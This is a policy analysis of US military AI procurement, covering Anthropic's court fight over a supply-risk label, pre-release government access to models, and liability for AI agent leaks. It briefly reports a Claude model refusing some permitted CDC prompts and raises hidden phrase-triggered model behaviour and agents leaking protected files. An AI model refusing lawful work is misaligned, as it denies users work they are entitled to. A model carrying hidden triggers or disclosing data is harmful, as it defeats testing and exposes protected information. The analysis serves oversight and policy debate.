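The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but reasoned that the company influences Claude whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

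Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

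The evidence clearly favours Anthropic on live interference. The department's concern about contract terms is more persuasive, because a contractor that runs the model might refuse a lawful request for fear of breaching them. A model's training can also obstruct users, even when its developer means no harm. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

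The concern about new versions is sound but applies to every vendor. As Judge Neomi Rao said of Claude at the appeals hearing, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, but the tests could miss behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. A promise to allow any lawful use does not reduce that risk. The 30-day target increases it, because the department will take new versions more often and have less time to test each one. The best protection is to keep the previous version ready and to have a second supplier.

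Michael sought more suppliers, all on "the same exact terms". Federal News Network reports that the eight companies that reached agreements for classified networks in May accepted "lawful operational use". The full contracts are not public, so it is unclear what technical controls each company keeps. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". A vendor that runs such a layer while the model is in use could have more practical control over operations than Anthropic had through its contractual limits. An authorising official should therefore ask who can change or switch off each filter, and whether the model keeps working if the vendor withdraws.

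### Government access before release

The government has also sought access to new models before their public release. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the NSA to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

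Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public use until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model more widely only after officials reportedly approved.

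Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched a competitor lose access to its market will treat a request as an order. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but wants Congress to set rules that include disclosure and court review. The government had reportedly finished the framework by early August but had not published it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

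One article in Just Security points out that the government would need authority from Congress to make the system mandatory, and that courts would otherwise block it. That is a good legal objection, but it doesn't address Conner's point about pressure, since a company that complies voluntarily has no order to challenge. Another Just Security article supports review before release and criticises the administration for not making it binding. The evidence so far is limited to two companies' experience in one summer. It would be clearer if a developer released a model despite the government's objections and suffered no penalty.

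Early access could be useful for federal networks because, added to the 30-day fielding target, it would give government testers up to 60 days with a new model. But the order focuses on cybersecurity dangers, and a test of whether a model can break into computers does not measure whether an office agent will save a file in the wrong folder. The benefit also depends on whether the NSA's group passes its results to the officials who sign ATOs.

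### Who answers for a leak

No law makes an AI agent responsible for anything, so responsibility falls on the people and companies around it.

| Party | What it controls | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the uploaded files, approval of messages | Discipline, loss of clearance, prosecution in serious cases |
| Authorising official | Which connections and conditions to approve | Criticism from auditors, loss of the role |
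| Contractor that builds or runs the agent | Settings, credentials, its own staff | Contract penalties, exclusion from future work, a fraud case |
| AI provider | The model, separation between customers, notice of changes | Contract claims, loss of certification or authorisation |

Under Obama's order on classified information, officials and contractors can face penalties for disclosures that are knowing, wilful or negligent. Suppose the supply officer's agent sends a protected file to the wrong unit through an approved email connector. If the officer could not see the message first, it would be hard to call the officer negligent. The authorising official, who allowed the agent to send email without review, would be more responsible. If the officer had clicked "allow" without reading the message, the officer would share the blame. A contractor who secretly connects a personal AI account takes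 a risk that no official has accepted.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the provider changes the model. Suppose an agent passes its tests and an official approves it. The provider then replaces the model, under rules that let it notify the agency afterwards, and the new model starts attaching entire email threads to its messages. The provider followed the rules, and the official approved only the earlier model. Unless the contract required testing or advance notice, the agency may have no claim against the provider and will bear the cost itself.

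Michael has argued that AI companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about how people could use their models as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The department also insists that companies may not restrict its lawful use of their models. These positions are compatible if the company is responsible for defects in the model and the department is responsible for how it uses the model. But the company then needs a safe way to warn the department that a model is unsuitable for a task.

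### Why a contractor might stay silent

A contractor that reports a leak can expect an investigation, extra costs and perhaps the loss of its next contract. If it stays silent, the leak may never be discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting would cost $2 million and that being caught hiding the leak would cost $20 million. A company that cared only about money would stay silent if it thought the chance of being caught was below 10%. An AI agent that acts under an employee's login can lower that chance. In the alleged incident on NIPRNet, which Accenture disputes, two months passed before anyone identified the agent.

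The government can influence whether contractors report security incidents. Defence procurement rules already make reporting less risky by providing that a reported incident is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security, although this doesn't protect a contractor that broke other rules. The False Claims Act makes concealing an incident riskier, because an employee who exposes a false claim can receive a share of the money the government recovers.

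In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had reported a security score of 104 out of 110 under NIST SP 800-171. A consultant later put the true score at −142, but the company took nearly a year to correct the record and did so only after it received a subpoena. It had also used an outside email service without making sure it met the FedRAMP Moderate baseline.

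The Anthropic ruling could give AI providers another reason to stay silent. Henderson warned that a replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors. A provider that finds its model unreliable for a military task might hesitate to restrict that use, since a good motive is no defence under the majority's reading. The department could reduce this fear by promising in its contracts not to treat a safety warning as a supply chain risk.

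### What Congress has required

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 established an AI Security Center at the NSA, whose tasks include promoting secure use of AI in national security systems. Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, required the Defense Department to adopt an AI security policy within 180 days. The policy must address prompt injection, data leakage, tampering with models and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

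Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department, and the department must write that framework into its procurement rules. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027.

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties, because they are statutory. But Congress let the department decide most of what they require, so it could satisfy section 1512 with either a strict test for every agent or a general instruction to test. The framework for suppliers could also draw on the contractor certification programme, CMMC, whose outside assessments the department suspended in July.

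Congress also relies on what the department chooses to tell it. Before using section 3252, the secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain the decision to congressional committees. Judge Lin found that Hegseth's letters did not describe any alternatives the department had considered. With an AI vendor, alternatives might have included keeping an older version of the model or restricting it to less critical systems.

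### What auditors have found

Auditors have repeatedly found that agencies do not follow their existing security rules. In 2020, the Defense Department's inspector general examined AI projects in the military services and at two contractors. Some did not enforce strong passwords, monitor their networks for unusual activity or fix known vulnerabilities.

In 2023, the same office found that the services were using authorised commercial clouds, but that their authorising officials had not reviewed all the required documents when granting and renewing ATOs. This is serious because the approval process assumes that the official understands the remaining risk. An official who signs without reading DISA's evidence is unlikely to notice that an AI agent has a new connector.

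Civilian agencies have similar weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied 15 cloud systems at four departments in 2023 and made 35 recommendations, some about monitoring. Agencies told GAO for its 2025 review of generative AI that they struggled to comply with existing policies, find enough technical staff and money, and keep their rules for users up to date.

These audits examined ordinary security and management, not whether an AI agent discloses data. Inspectors general could test that directly by using accounts that should not have access to marked dummy files to ask an agency's AI agents for them.

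### What secrecy hides

Outsiders have fewer ways to check AI on classified networks. OMB's AI memoranda do not cover these systems, and the department usually keeps their authorisation documents and test results secret. The January strategy has a classified annex. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a public list of an agent's weaknesses would help an attacker.

Inspectors general, cleared GAO staff and some congressional committees can examine classified systems, but the public may see only a short summary of what they find. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests, and a vendor can announce that the military uses its product without showing how well the product protects data.

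Lawsuits can reveal more. Judge Lin's order explains who tests Claude before military use, what the vendor can see and why it cannot switch the model off. The public learned much of this only because the department tried to exclude the vendor and had to defend its reasons in court. The eight companies with agreements for classified networks have had no such dispute, so there is no court record of how their models run.

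The department could publish some figures at little risk, including the number of AI agents authorised at each classification level, the number of spills involving them, and the number of ATOs that relied on a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board. None of these figures would identify a system or a weakness, but they would show Congress and the public whether faster approval was leading to more spills.
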